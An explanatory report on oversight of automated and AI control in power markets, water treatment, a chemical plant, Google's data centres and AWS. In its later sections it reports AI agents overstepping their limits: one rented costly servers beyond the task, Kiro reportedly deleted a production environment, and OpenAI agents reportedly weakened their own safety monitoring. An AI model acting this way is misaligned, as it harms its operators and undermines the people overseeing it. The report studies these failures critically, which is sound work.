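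One of Tesla's own updates caused the fault at Hornsdale, and a single simulated drop in frequency was enough to find it. Tesla is right that nobody can test every outcome, but bidding software could be tested in similarly simple ways after each update, such as by checking whether its offers match the battery's registered capabilities and whether it stops when the price data fail.

Neoen's main concern was a proposed duty to be able to suspend, limit or amend any bidding model at any time. It considers the tools indispensable for running many assets across several markets. That reliance is a reason to have a fallback ready. A simple one is for a trader to enter fixed bids by hand, as Mosaic allows, or withdraw the battery until the software works again. Either option would cost money and need somebody on duty. Fluence maintains that every unit has at least one trader on shift around the clock,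 but AEMC's staff had heard that some teams leave the auto-bidder running overnight with no trader, which would break the market's rules.

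## Water and chemical plants run by learned controllers

A wrong command at a waterworks or chemical plant can change the water or chemicals it produces. Two plants in East Asia have nevertheless let learned software run parts of their processes for years. At Hwaseong, south of Seoul, the public company K-water lets AI set chemical doses for drinking water. At Yokkaichi in Japan, an AI controller adjusts two valves on a column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber.

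### How a water plant chooses a dose

River water carries clay, algae and other particles that are too fine to settle by themselves. Most have a slight negative charge, so they repel each other. A coagulant, usually an aluminium salt, neutralises the charge, and gentle stirring then makes the particles collide and clump. The clumps sink in a settling basin, and filters catch most of what remains.

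The Hwaseong plant can treat 260,000 cubic metres of water a day, which would take 5.2 tonnes of coagulant at a dose of 20 milligrams per litre. Too little coagulant leaves the water cloudy and clogs the filters, and the remaining particles can shield germs from chlorine. Too much wastes chemicals, produces extra sludge and can leave aluminium in the water. A large overdose can also give the particles a positive charge, so that they repel each other again.

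No instrument measures the right dose directly, so operators test samples in a laboratory, consult a reference table and use their experience. They take more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water, according to *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a presentation by a K-water employee. *A precise dosing system based on a coagulation reaction model* reports that operators also often use a higher dose than necessary to be sure of meeting purification standards.

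#### What the model learned

K-water's software reads the incoming water's cloudiness (turbidity), acidity, temperature and electrical conductivity. It assigns the water to one of ten types, then uses a model for that type to predict the dose.

The developers started with 26 possible inputs, according to *AI and Digital Twin Water Treatment Plant*, a set of Korean lecture slides about Hwaseong. One was the count of *Synedra*, an alga that clogs filters, but the model needed data every minute and staff shared those counts through a chat app. None of the four final inputs measures algae. Shin still lists "excessive algae" as a type of water, so the software presumably infers it from the other readings. A reviewer would want to know how well this inference works during an algal bloom.

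On past data, the models scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on R², where 1 means perfect prediction. The models learned from three years of manual operation, so a high score mainly shows that they can reproduce the doses operators chose, including any overdoses. Readings taken a minute apart are also nearly identical, so splitting them at random between training and testing could inflate the scores.

The lecture slides claim only a 4 percent cut in coagulant, worth about 10 million won (US$7,000) a year, possibly because the controller imitates cautious operators. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a page from the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, reports a 14 percent cut in chemical use. Neither source explains its baseline.

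### When Hwaseong's staff take over

The software recalculates every one to five minutes. It can set the inlet valve, the coagulant, chlorine and ozone doses, the stirring speed, and the schedules for filtering water and collecting sludge. Staff don't approve each change, but they can intervene, and they can choose to use the AI on only some processes.

The clearest account of the limits of K-water's AI comes from *Attending the 2024 Asian Waterworks Human Resources Network Conference* (Tsai, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports what K-water told visitors from Taiwan's state water company and other utilities. The AI has full control while water quality stays within a set range. If the water leaves that range, the AI alerts the staff on shift, who adjust the plant until the readings return to normal. Turbidity is usually below 50 units and exceeds 100 about five times a year. The report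 doesn't give the range, so it is unclear how often staff have to take over.

Blue Dot Network, by contrast, says the system "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises", such as turbidity after heavy rain. The visitors' account is more credible because they had asked K-water how the plant ran and were willing to criticise it in their report, for instance for a strong smell of chlorine in the filter building.

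The range determines when the AI may act but does not cap the dose. If a turbidity sensor drifted, the AI could mistake dirty water for ordinary water, keep control and choose the wrong dose. Sensors later in the process would probably detect the mistake, but settling typically takes hours. Tsai and colleagues also wondered how K-water keeps the plant's 25,000 or so monitoring devices in working order. K-water does not appear to have published any dose limit enforced outside the AI, although the dosing pumps must have a maximum rate.

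This arrangement leaves people with the water that is hardest to treat. In its summary of the same visit, A1-HRD (2025), the network of Asian water utilities that organised it, describes human involvement in dosing as minimal and says each shift team has four people. Operators who rarely choose a dose on ordinary days may have to choose one quickly in a storm, with less practice than before.

### The national rollout

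K-water extended the system from Hwaseong to its other large plants through a programme run by South Korea's environment ministry. The government paid 30 percent of the US$34.6 million cost. The programme covered 43 plants by 2024, and *MakinaRocks brings generative AI to tap-water production* (Lee, 2026) gives the number as 44. It also describes a plan to add generative AI to these plants' systems to support their operators, which would not give it control of equipment.

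The checks on K-water's system came worryingly late. In Shin's timeline, K-water expanded the system from 2022 to 2024 but verified its performance in 2024, when most of the construction must already have been under way. Blue Dot Network certified Hwaseong in late 2025, too late to serve as a review before the rollout. The same is true of the international standard for designing and evaluating such plants, which K-water is leading work on and expected to finish by 2027.

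The ministry also sets South Korea's drinking-water standards, so it was promoting the technology while regulating the water it treated. Water from the plants still had to meet those standards, but testing the water shows only whether a dose worked. No public source appears to show that a regulator examined the dosing software before it took control.

A related programme gives some reason for concern about the ministry's reviews. Kim (2026), in *Smart sewage plants costing 60 billion won had no performance standard*, reports that the ministry funded a pilot of automation at 17 sewage works without first defining success, and that five of the works used more electricity or chemicals during the project. Sewage works differ from drinking-water plants, and Kim's figures don't show that AI caused the increases.

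K-water expects the 43 plants to save about $6.8 million a year, which would repay the investment in five years. Almost half of the savings would come from cheaper equipment inspections. Chemicals account for $1.94 million, or $45,000 per plant, about six times the coagulant savings reported in the lecture slides for Hwaseong. Other plants may be larger, and the national figure includes disinfectants, but K-water would need to explain a gap of that size. K-water also sells the technology abroad, so its savings figures deserve the same caution as a vendor's.

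### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The butadiene column belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials. The column uses heat to separate butadiene from other substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible, because steam had to make up any shortfall. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature could upset the balance.

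Most of the plant already ran automatically. Its basic controllers use the proportional rule from the cooling-pump example, but also respond to how long an error has lasted and how fast it is changing. More advanced software uses a model of the process to choose setpoints for those controllers. Neither method could control this column, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, around the clock.

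The replacement was Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement-learning method that the control-systems maker Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. FKDPP chooses the valve positions directly, with no conventional controller in between.

In reinforcement learning, much depends on the reward. The companies haven't published theirs, but a simple version would be:

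reward = −(level error)² − weight × steam used

If the weight on steam is too high, the controller learns to save energy by letting the level drift, and if it is too low, the controller holds the level steady but wastes heat. Engineers choose this weight before training starts, and their choice affects both safety and quality.

#### From simulator to direct control

A joint announcement by Yokogawa and JSR (Yokogawa, 2022) describes an 18-month project that began in August 2020. The AI first learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then compared its choices with past operating data, including data from when problems occurred. They also ran it on live data and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

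The AI then spent six months in advisory mode, in which operators reviewed its proposed valve settings and entered the ones they accepted, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 Control Global article that Yokogawa sponsored. Engineers retrained the AI if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Google also moved from advice to control, and neither company has said how often its operators rejected the advice.

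The learned controller ran the column directly for 35 days, starting on 17 January 2022. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that nobody had to take over manually and that the column made no substandard product.

The operators were more nervous than this suggests. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't considered. Another employee says the AI can operate both valves at once, which a person can't. If so, six months of manual entry could not fully show operators what direct control would look like.

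ENEOS says operators can stop the AI and return to normal control, yet the operators who called felt they should ask first. An operator who suspects a dangerous fault at 3 am shouldn't need to reach a manager before stopping the AI.

#### What the results show

Yokogawa (2023) announced the permanent adoption of the AI controller after nearly a year of testing, during which temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Sakura says the AI has run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Its continued use is the best evidence that the system works, because a manufacturer would be unlikely to keep a controller that regularly spoiled its product.

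The companies report a 40 percent cut in steam compared with manual control, but a footnote in the announcement limits this figure to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that was, for example, a quarter of the column's total steam use, the total saving would be 10 percent. The companies do not give the tonnage of steam or a comparison that adjusts for weather and feedstock.

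Yokogawa's claim that the AI model is robust has weaker support. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and treats this as proof. Yokogawa's later account says a new, more stable version went into use in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Perhaps the old model would have kept working and the engineers simply had a better one. Still, the four years of operation probably cover more than one version, and the companies don't say whether each new version goes through the six months of human review again.

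ENEOS employees supplied much of this evidence, but nearly all of it reached the public through Yokogawa's announcements, website or sponsored coverage. The employees said the model's reliability is "100%", which is best read as satisfaction with the product. No independent engineer appears to have published measurements from the column.

### Who could refuse at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa proposed the trial, and JSR chose the column and was responsible for evaluating safety. It made sense for JSR to judge the risk, since it would suffer any accident. Japan's industry ministry subsidised the project through an industrial safety programme. It could have declined to fund the project, but a subsidy decision is not a safety approval.

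The two companies' project leads had served together on the committee that wrote the ministry's guidelines for judging AI reliability in plants. They were unusually well qualified, but they were not outsiders. There is no public sign of an independent reviewer who could have blocked direct control.

| | Hwaseong | Yokkaichi |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI sets | Doses, valves, speeds and schedules across eight processes | Two valve positions |
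| Trial before full use | One year of trial operation | Simulator, then six months of advice, then 35 days of direct control |
| Known limits | AI runs only while water quality is within a set range | Fixed rules constrain the AI, and it aims to keep the level within 5% of target |
| Fallback | Staff adjust the plant | Operators return to the ordinary control system |
| Separate shutdown | No public description found | Existing interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment |

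If Yokkaichi returns to ordinary control, someone has to operate the two valves manually again, because conventional automation never managed them. ENEOS adopted AI partly because experienced staff were retiring, and fewer people will remember how to operate the valves the longer the AI runs well.

### The layer that shuts a plant down

Sakura says the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Chemical plants usually have a safety instrumented system, separate from the equipment that controls normal production, with its own sensors, logic and means of stopping the process.

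Suppose a column normally runs at 5 bar and becomes dangerous at 8. The safety system might close a dedicated steam valve at 7 bar, even if the controller is signaling for more heat. It works the same way whether the controller is a person, a fixed formula or a neural network. Engineers often require two out of three sensors to agree before the system acts, as in some grid protection schemes.

This protection is strong but imperfect. Suppose the safety system fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the controller drives the pressure to 7 bar once in ten years, a dangerous event will occur on average once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller reached 7 bar every year, a dangerous event would occur on average once in 100 years, even with the same safety system. An owner should therefore count how often the plant approaches its shutdown limits before and after handing over control.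 ENEOS has not published such a count.

The AI and the safety system also have to be separate in practice. An AI with write access to the safety system could change the 7-bar limit, and a faulty sensor shared by both systems could give both a wrong reading. Plant staff at Yokkaichi mention safety instrumentation, and the 2022 announcement lists interlocks, emergency shutdown and fire protection. Neither source specifies which measurements would shut down this column, or whether the AI shares any sensors with the shutdown equipment.

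A safety instrumented system is less useful against a wrong coagulant dose, because water quality may worsen gradually and stopping the plant eventually cuts off a city's supply. The Hwaseong plant can stop sending out bad water and rely on its stored water, but someone has to correct the dose before that runs out.

At Yokkaichi, staff want to use FKDPP next in the polymerisation plant, which turns butadiene into rubber. That reaction releases heat, so closing a steam valve may not stop it. The safety system would need another way to make the process safe, such as emergency cooling or a chemical that halts the reaction.

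## Software that allots computing capacity at Google

Data centre operators use software called a cluster scheduler to assign each job to machines and set how much processor time and memory it can use. Google's scheduler is called Borg. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes it running hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each.

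Google later automated two parts of this work that engineers used to do. A system called Autopilot now sets the limits for many jobs, and an AI system wrote the rule that helps Borg choose between machines.

### Asking for too much or too little

A Borg job consists of one or more tasks, usually identical copies of a program running on several machines. Suppose a machine has 64 GB of memory, and each task of a job needs 8 GB at its busiest. The job's owner has to say in advance how much memory to reserve.

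| Reserved per task | Tasks that fit | Result at the busiest moment |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | 4 | Half the machine's memory is idle |
| 9 GB | 7 | 8 GB is idle |
| 7 GB | 9 | The tasks need 72 GB, so some of them fail |

Borg can enforce a memory limit strictly, by killing any task that exceeds it, or loosely, by killing tasks over their limit only when the machine runs short of memory. A task that exceeds its processor limit merely slows down when other tasks need the processor.

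Google charges its teams for the computing capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it, and a quota caps the total that each can reserve in a cluster. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020), in *Autopilot*, report that these incentives had only a limited effect. A team whose service crashes usually loses far more than it would have saved by reserving less, so teams asked for too much.

### How Autopilot chooses a limit

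Autopilot reads each job's recent usage in five-minute blocks and sends new limits to Borg. It can also change the number of tasks. The job's owner doesn't approve each change, so this is closed-loop control.

The simpler of its two methods sets a job's memory limit from its recent use, halving the weight of each reading for every 48 hours of age. For jobs that tolerate failures poorly, it uses the recent peak instead. It then adds a safety margin of 10 to 15 percent, which is smaller for large limits, so a peak of 8 GB becomes a limit of about 9 GB.

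The other method learns which of many small models suits each job. Every model gives each possible limit a cost:

cost = a × (readings above the limit) + b × (readings below the limit) + a penalty if the limit changes

Each model picks the limit that scores best and adds its own safety margin. Autopilot then uses the model that would have performed best on that job's history, with a penalty for frequent switching.

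Suppose a task used 6 GB in 90 readings and 8 GB in another 10. A 6 GB limit has 10 readings above it and none below, while an 8 GB limit has none above and 90 below. With a = 20 and b = 1, and ignoring the penalty for changes, the 6 GB limit scores 200 and the 8 GB limit scores 90, so the model picks 8 GB, which has the lower score. With a = 5, the 6 GB limit scores 50 and the model picks it, though the task would exceed that limit a tenth of the time before the safety margin is added.

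Engineers choose these weights by simulating Autopilot on recorded jobs. As with the reward for the butadiene column at Yokkaichi, the weights determine how much risk the software takes to save resources. Google kept the models simple so it could explain each limit to the job's owner.

### Savings and failures

Rzadca and colleagues compared four groups of 5,000 jobs over a month. They counted a day as severe for a job if memory failures killed at least five of its tasks or a seventh of them, whichever was greater.

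| Who set the limit | Reserved memory that went unused, on average | Days with no memory failures | Severe days |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, strict enforcement | 60% | 98.7% | 807 |
| People, loose enforcement | 46% | 97.5% | 994 |
| Autopilot, simpler method | 31% | Over 99.5% | 131 |
| Autopilot, learned method | 23% | Over 99.5% | 98 |

Autopilot wasted less memory and caused fewer failures, even though tighter limits would normally cause more. The paper's headline figure, a tenfold drop in severe cases, is for the learned method compared with loose manual limits. Compared with strict manual limits, the drop is about eightfold.

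However, the groups may have differed in other ways. Google couldn't assign large jobs to Autopilot at random because the jobs' owners had to consent, and some owners may have kept manual limits because their jobs were hard to predict.

A second comparison avoids much of this problem by following 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. On average, the share of their memory that went unused fell from 75 to 20 percent, and the memory they wasted fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. Days with at least one memory failure fell from 348 to 48. But Autopilot also moves jobs to loose enforcement, and almost all of these had been under strict enforcement. That change alone could account for some of the drop in failures.

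### How teams came to use it

Google tests a new Autopilot method in stages. The method first runs on recorded usage, then in shadow mode on live data. Next it sets real limits for a small fraction of users in one cluster. If the results are good, Google extends it one cluster at a time, several hours apart, and can reverse the change.

At first, Autopilot controlled only jobs whose owners had turned it on. A dashboard showed other owners the limits it would have chosen, so they could watch it for weeks before deciding. Google later made Autopilot the default for all new jobs and for existing jobs that reserved up to about ten machines' worth of resources. Google told teams well in advance and let them opt out. In 2020, owners of larger existing jobs still had to opt in, though Google was moving towards making Autopilot the default for those jobs too. By then, jobs under Autopilot accounted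 for over 48 percent of Google's computing use.

Each owner could therefore opt a single job out without stopping the system for anyone else. Rzadca and colleagues report practically no backlash against automatic enrolment, but this is weak evidence that teams agreed to it, because teams that never read the notice wouldn't have complained either.

It would have been impractical for engineers to approve each change Autopilot made. People made 334 changes in a month to 10,000 jobs with manual limits, and Autopilot changes a job's limits a few hundred times as often. At 300 times the manual rate, it would make about 100,000 changes a month to the same number of jobs. If approving each one took the half hour that Rzadca and colleagues allow for a manual change, the work would occupy about 300 full-time engineers.

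Owners can instead set upper and lower bounds on what Autopilot may choose, and the team's quota still applies. These bounds matter when a program is faulty. After an update, one job with a manual limit began to leak memory, taking more without releasing any. Its tasks started failing at about 5:30 pm, and an engineer raised the limit two hours later. Rzadca and colleagues think Autopilot would have raised it automatically and given the engineers more time to find the leak. They are probably right, but the same behaviour lets a faulty program keep taking memory until it reaches a bound, the quota or the size of the machine.

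Google can accept mistakes that a chemical plant could not, because it designs most jobs to survive losing a few tasks and Borg typically finds another machine for a lost task in tens of seconds.

### A scheduling rule written by AI

Borg must also choose among the machines that have room for a task. A poor choice leaves capacity unusable, because a machine with no memory left can't take more work even if it has free processor cores.

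Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an AI system that found a better rule for allotting computing capacity. Language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the models try to improve the most promising ones. When Google DeepMind announced the system in May 2025, Google's Borg software had already been using the rule for over a year. The rule recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources on average.

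The rule fits on one line:

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the task would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg favours machines with higher scores, though it also weighs other objectives. The last two terms have the smallest sum when c and m are equal, so the rule gives higher scores to machines where the task would use up both resources evenly.

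Take a task that needs 2 cores and 8 GB:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Left over afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cores, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 | 2 cores, 56 GB |
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 6 cores, 24 GB |
| 2 cores, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 | Nothing |

The rule picks the machine with 8 free cores. On the machine with 64 GB free, the task would leave only two cores for 56 GB of memory, so much of that memory might go unused.

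AlphaEvolve has no part in these choices because it finished its work before the rule went live. Borg applies the same formula every time, so an engineer can check it for problems by hand. The table, for instance, shows that the rule ranks an emptier machine above one the task would fill exactly. A reviewer might worry that small tasks would then spread across the cluster and leave no machine with room for a large one, and could ask for a simulation of that case before approving the rule.

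Google preferred AlphaEvolve's code to a deep reinforcement learning approach partly because the code performed better and partly because engineers can read and debug it. A neural network that chose machines in real time would be much harder to review, as would a learned grid protection scheme.

The rule also has limited control, because Borg first finds the machines that can run the task and the rule only ranks them. A bad rule could waste capacity across all of Google's data centres, but it couldn't put a task on a machine without room for it.

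Nobody could tell just by reading the formula that it would save 0.7 percent, so testing it was equally important. Google scored candidate rules in a simulator using past snapshots of its workloads, then checked the best one on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen. Measurements after the launch matched the simulator's results. Google DeepMind gives no margin of error for the saving and doesn't say which engineers reviewed the rule or who approved its use.

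That review may become harder to keep up. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the system a core component of Google's infrastructure. The system found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small store of data for quick access, in two days instead of months. It also improved how Google's Spanner database reorganises stored data, which reduced extra writing by 20 percent. If new rules arrive in days, engineers will be tempted to rely on the automatic tests and skip reading the rules.

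### AI agents that rent servers

An AI agent with access to a cloud account can decide how many machines a task needs. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which someone gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and told it to scan a hobbyist computer network. The agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, then repeatedly reran its setup and duplicated the servers. The account's owner found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531, which AWS eventually reduced to $1,894. Commenters estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

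The owner had approved the task and the access, but not the servers. A budget alert would have come too late, since AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours. A rule forbidding large servers in the agent's account would have blocked the requests, and an alert on each launch would have arrived within minutes. Like the blocking rule, Google's internal quotas act before money is spent, because they limit what a team can reserve.

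Cloud companies introduced spending caps in 2026, but the caps have large gaps. *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (Willison, 2026) reports that AWS launched a monthly limit in September that pauses a project, initially for a limited number of customers. Google's caps are now generally available, according to *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (InfoQ, 2026). They cover only four services, and customers still pay for any overrun before a cap takes effect. The four services don't include ordinary rented servers, so a cap wouldn't stop an agent from making the same mistake on Google's cloud.

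Willison, a software developer, wants hard caps to be the default, with a checkbox for customers who would rather risk going without one. A cap can shut down a service that a business depends on. Giving the agent its own account, as InfoQ recommends, avoids most of this problem, because the cap can then stop the agent without affecting the company's website.

Choosing a budget is still difficult. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Cloud Costs Are Making Enterprise Budgets Harder to Predict* (2026) cites Microsoft research in which the amount of text the models processed varied up to 30-fold between runs of the same coding task. If the cheapest run costs $2, another could cost $60, and a $20 budget would cut it off.

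The customer usually decides what an agent may do. AWS lets customers restrict its cost-management agent through access permissions. The FinOps Foundation, an industry group for managing cloud spending, recommends giving agents a narrow job with clear boundaries instead of broad control of production systems. In a small company, the person who sets those boundaries may also be the one who wants the agent to proceed, so there may be no prior review.

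Amazon took nearly five months to notice that it had spent $1.8 million on a failed coding project using Anthropic's Claude, according to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026). The money seems to have gone toward use of the model, not servers that agents had rented. Software with write access to a cloud can cause worse problems than overspending, as Amazon's outages of October and December 2025 showed.

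None of these cases shows who approves computing capacity for agents that run experiments inside an AI company. A spending cap might do little to limit such an agent, because the company may already own or lease the machines, and the agent could then take a thousand of them without creating a new bill. A quota on machines would still work if the agent couldn't raise it.

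## Amazon's cloud outages of October and December 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a very large outage in October 2025 and a small one in December. Fixed automation, with no AI, caused the October outage. The December outage happened while an AI coding agent called Kiro was making changes, and Amazon and some of its employees disagree about how much the agent was to blame.

| | October | December |
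|---|---|---|
| What went down | The DynamoDB database and most other services in the Northern Virginia region | Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of two mainland China regions |
| How long | About 14.5 hours | 13 hours, according to employees; Amazon calls it "brief" |
| What made the harmful change | Fixed automation | Reportedly Kiro |
| Public evidence | A detailed technical account from Amazon | Anonymous employees and short company statements |

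Northern Virginia is AWS's most popular region, according to InfoQ (2025), and the October outage disrupted Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit, among others. Reuters called the outage the biggest internet disruption since the failure at the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike a year earlier, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *AWS down* (2025). Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the December outage.

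### How the database lost its address

To reach DynamoDB, a program first looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns numerical addresses. These belong to load balancers, machines that spread incoming requests across many servers. The set of available load balancers changes as Amazon adds capacity and hardware fails, so software has to keep the addresses up to date.

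AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that distributed traffic among load balancers. A Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly produced a new plan, listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. Three Enactors, in separate groups of data centres, put the plans into effect. They worked independently so that updates would continue if one failed.

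Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It did not repeat the check as it worked through a list of addresses. In October, one Enactor was badly delayed partway through its list. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events comes from Amazon's account.

| Enactor A | Enactor B | Plan in use at DynamoDB's main address |
|---|---|---|
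| Confirms that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, then gets delayed | Idle | 99 |
| Still retrying other addresses | Applies plan 130 everywhere | 130 |
| Reaches the main address and applies plan 100 | Begins deleting old plans | 100 |
| Continues | Deletes plan 100 because it is so old | None |

Deleting the plan removed every numerical address for DynamoDB in the region. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

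Both Enactors followed their rules, and the harm came from the order in which they acted. As with the S Line scheme in 2011, no component had broken. Amazon ran several Enactors to make the system more reliable, but this fault could occur only when at least two were running.

Simple limits would probably have prevented the October outage. The software could have repeated the age check as part of each update, refused to delete a plan that was in use, or refused to leave a major service with no addresses. Like the 22 °C floor on the cooling pump, the last limit blocks a bad result without anyone having to foresee the cause.

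### How the failure spread

The address disappeared at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and had restored the records by 2:25 am. Customers could connect again by 2:40 am, but the outage as a whole lasted until 2:20 pm, so about 80 percent of it came after Amazon had fixed the original fault.

Much of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Servers already running stayed healthy. But EC2's management software keeps a lease on each physical machine and won't start a new virtual server on a machine without a lease. It renews the leases every few minutes using the DynamoDB database. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue.

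Amazon had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting selected parts of the management software, and by 5:28 every machine had a lease again. A second backlog then built up in the software that sends network settings to new servers, so for several hours some of those servers started without a working connection.

The missing network settings also disrupted Amazon's network load balancers, which automatically test the equipment behind them and stop using anything that fails. They were testing new servers whose settings hadn't arrived, so healthy equipment failed one check and passed the next. The software kept removing equipment and putting it back, and eventually it began taking whole groups of data centres out of use. At 9:36 am engineers turned off this automatic failover, which restored the healthy capacity and ended the connection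 errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 pm.

The engineers could therefore stop the automation, and stopping it helped. They were slower at the start partly because the outage had damaged some of their own tools, which they had to repair first. Customers couldn't open a support case until 2:40 am because a system that checks accounts was returning wrong results. Amazon had designed the support centre to cope if that system failed to respond, but not if it returned wrong results.

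#### What Amazon switched off

Amazon disabled the DynamoDB Planner and Enactors worldwide, although the fault had appeared in only one region. It said it would fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on. Amazon doesn't explain how it kept the DNS records current in the meantime, which can't have been easy, since services like DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of them.

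The company also planned to cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, the same kind of limit as the caps on step size in the Korean air-handling trial. For EC2, it was building a test of the recovery process that had failed that night.

All of these measures came after the outage. Amazon's account doesn't cover who originally approved the automation, or whether anyone had tested what happens when one Enactor falls far behind another.

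### What Kiro reportedly did in December

Kiro is an AI agent that writes code and runs commands. Amazon's engineers use it, and the company also sells it to customers. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro change an AWS system in mid-December. According to GeekWire, those people said the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the set of servers and settings on which a service runs.

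This can be a sensible repair on a test system. Engineers often rebuild a test environment from scratch because it is quicker than finding the fault, and nobody outside the team notices. Rebuilding a production system, the one that customers use, takes the service down until the work is finished.

Amazon confirmed the outage but, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. It is also unclear what problem Kiro was trying to fix, so it is hard to judge how unreasonable its choice was.

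The Financial Times' sources described a second recent disruption involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the company had denied only that it affected AWS.

### How an agent gets its operator's permissions

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. An engineer's computer holds credentials for a role and sends them with each command. AWS then checks whether the role allows that command, and the check is the same whether a person or an agent wrote it.

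Classmethod's *Safe AWS operations with AI* (2026) explains that Kiro's command-line version can find these credentials in the same places as Amazon's ordinary command-line tools, including files on the user's computer. An engineer who starts Kiro on a machine already set up for work may not have to grant it anything, and the agent can then do whatever her credentials allow, which may include deleting a production environment.

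Amazon hasn't published details of the December setup, but its explanation fits this pattern. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Employees also said the AI tools had the same permissions as staff, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

It is possible to give an agent less. AWS's security blog describes how an agent can request temporary credentials with their own, narrower policy. The result is an overlap:

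what the agent can do = what the role allows ∩ what the temporary policy allows

If the role can read data, change settings and delete servers, but the temporary policy allows only the first two, AWS will block any deletion, even one that the agent has judged correct and the engineer has approved. Classmethod's blog shows how to build something similar for Kiro, with extra permissions available when a task needs them. However, someone has to set this up, whereas letting the agent inherit the engineer's credentials takes no effort.

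#### The two missing approvals

Two approval steps might have stopped the deletion. By default, Kiro asks its user for authorisation before it acts. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* relays that Kiro's changes also normally need approval from two people.

The second approval probably failed because it depended on permissions. An engineer who can't change production alone has to get a colleague to review the change. This engineer's role evidently allowed the change without a review, so neither the engineer nor the agent needed one.

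It is less clear whether Kiro asked for approval before the deletion. Amazon described the default setting but did not say whether it was on. The engineer may have approved the deletion, or may have told Kiro earlier to stop asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the latter.

In November 2025, a month before the outage, Amazon warned in Kiro's documentation that users should let the agent run every tool without asking for approval only in development or testing, "never in production", and should give it minimal credentials when they did. There's no public evidence that the engineer in December used this setting, but the warning covers the same combination of broad access and freedom to act.

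Even with approval prompts on, the agent keeps its access. According to Kiro's documentation, supervised mode, in which a person reviews the agent's changes, is "not a security control". Approval fatigue makes such reviews unreliable. Written instructions are weaker still. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

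### User error or foreseeable failure

Amazon attributes the December outage to "user error, not AI error". According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon considers AI's involvement a coincidence because the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. The senior employee who spoke to the Financial Times called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

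Amazon's case is reasonable, because an agent with a narrower role couldn't have deleted the environment, however bad its judgement. People also cause outages with permissions they are supposed to have. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes how an authorised employee investigating a billing problem in February 2017 mistyped part of a command and removed far more servers than intended. That outage was much more serious than the one in December and involved no AI.

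But "coincidence" is too strong a word if the reported deletion took place. The employee in 2017 made a typing error while trying to do something small, whereas Kiro reportedly chose deletion deliberately, as a repair. As with the facilities engineer's account in the cooling-pump example, a role that is safe for a person may not be safe for an agent that treats deletion as a routine fix. Amazon also has a commercial reason to play down the agent's part, because it sells Kiro.

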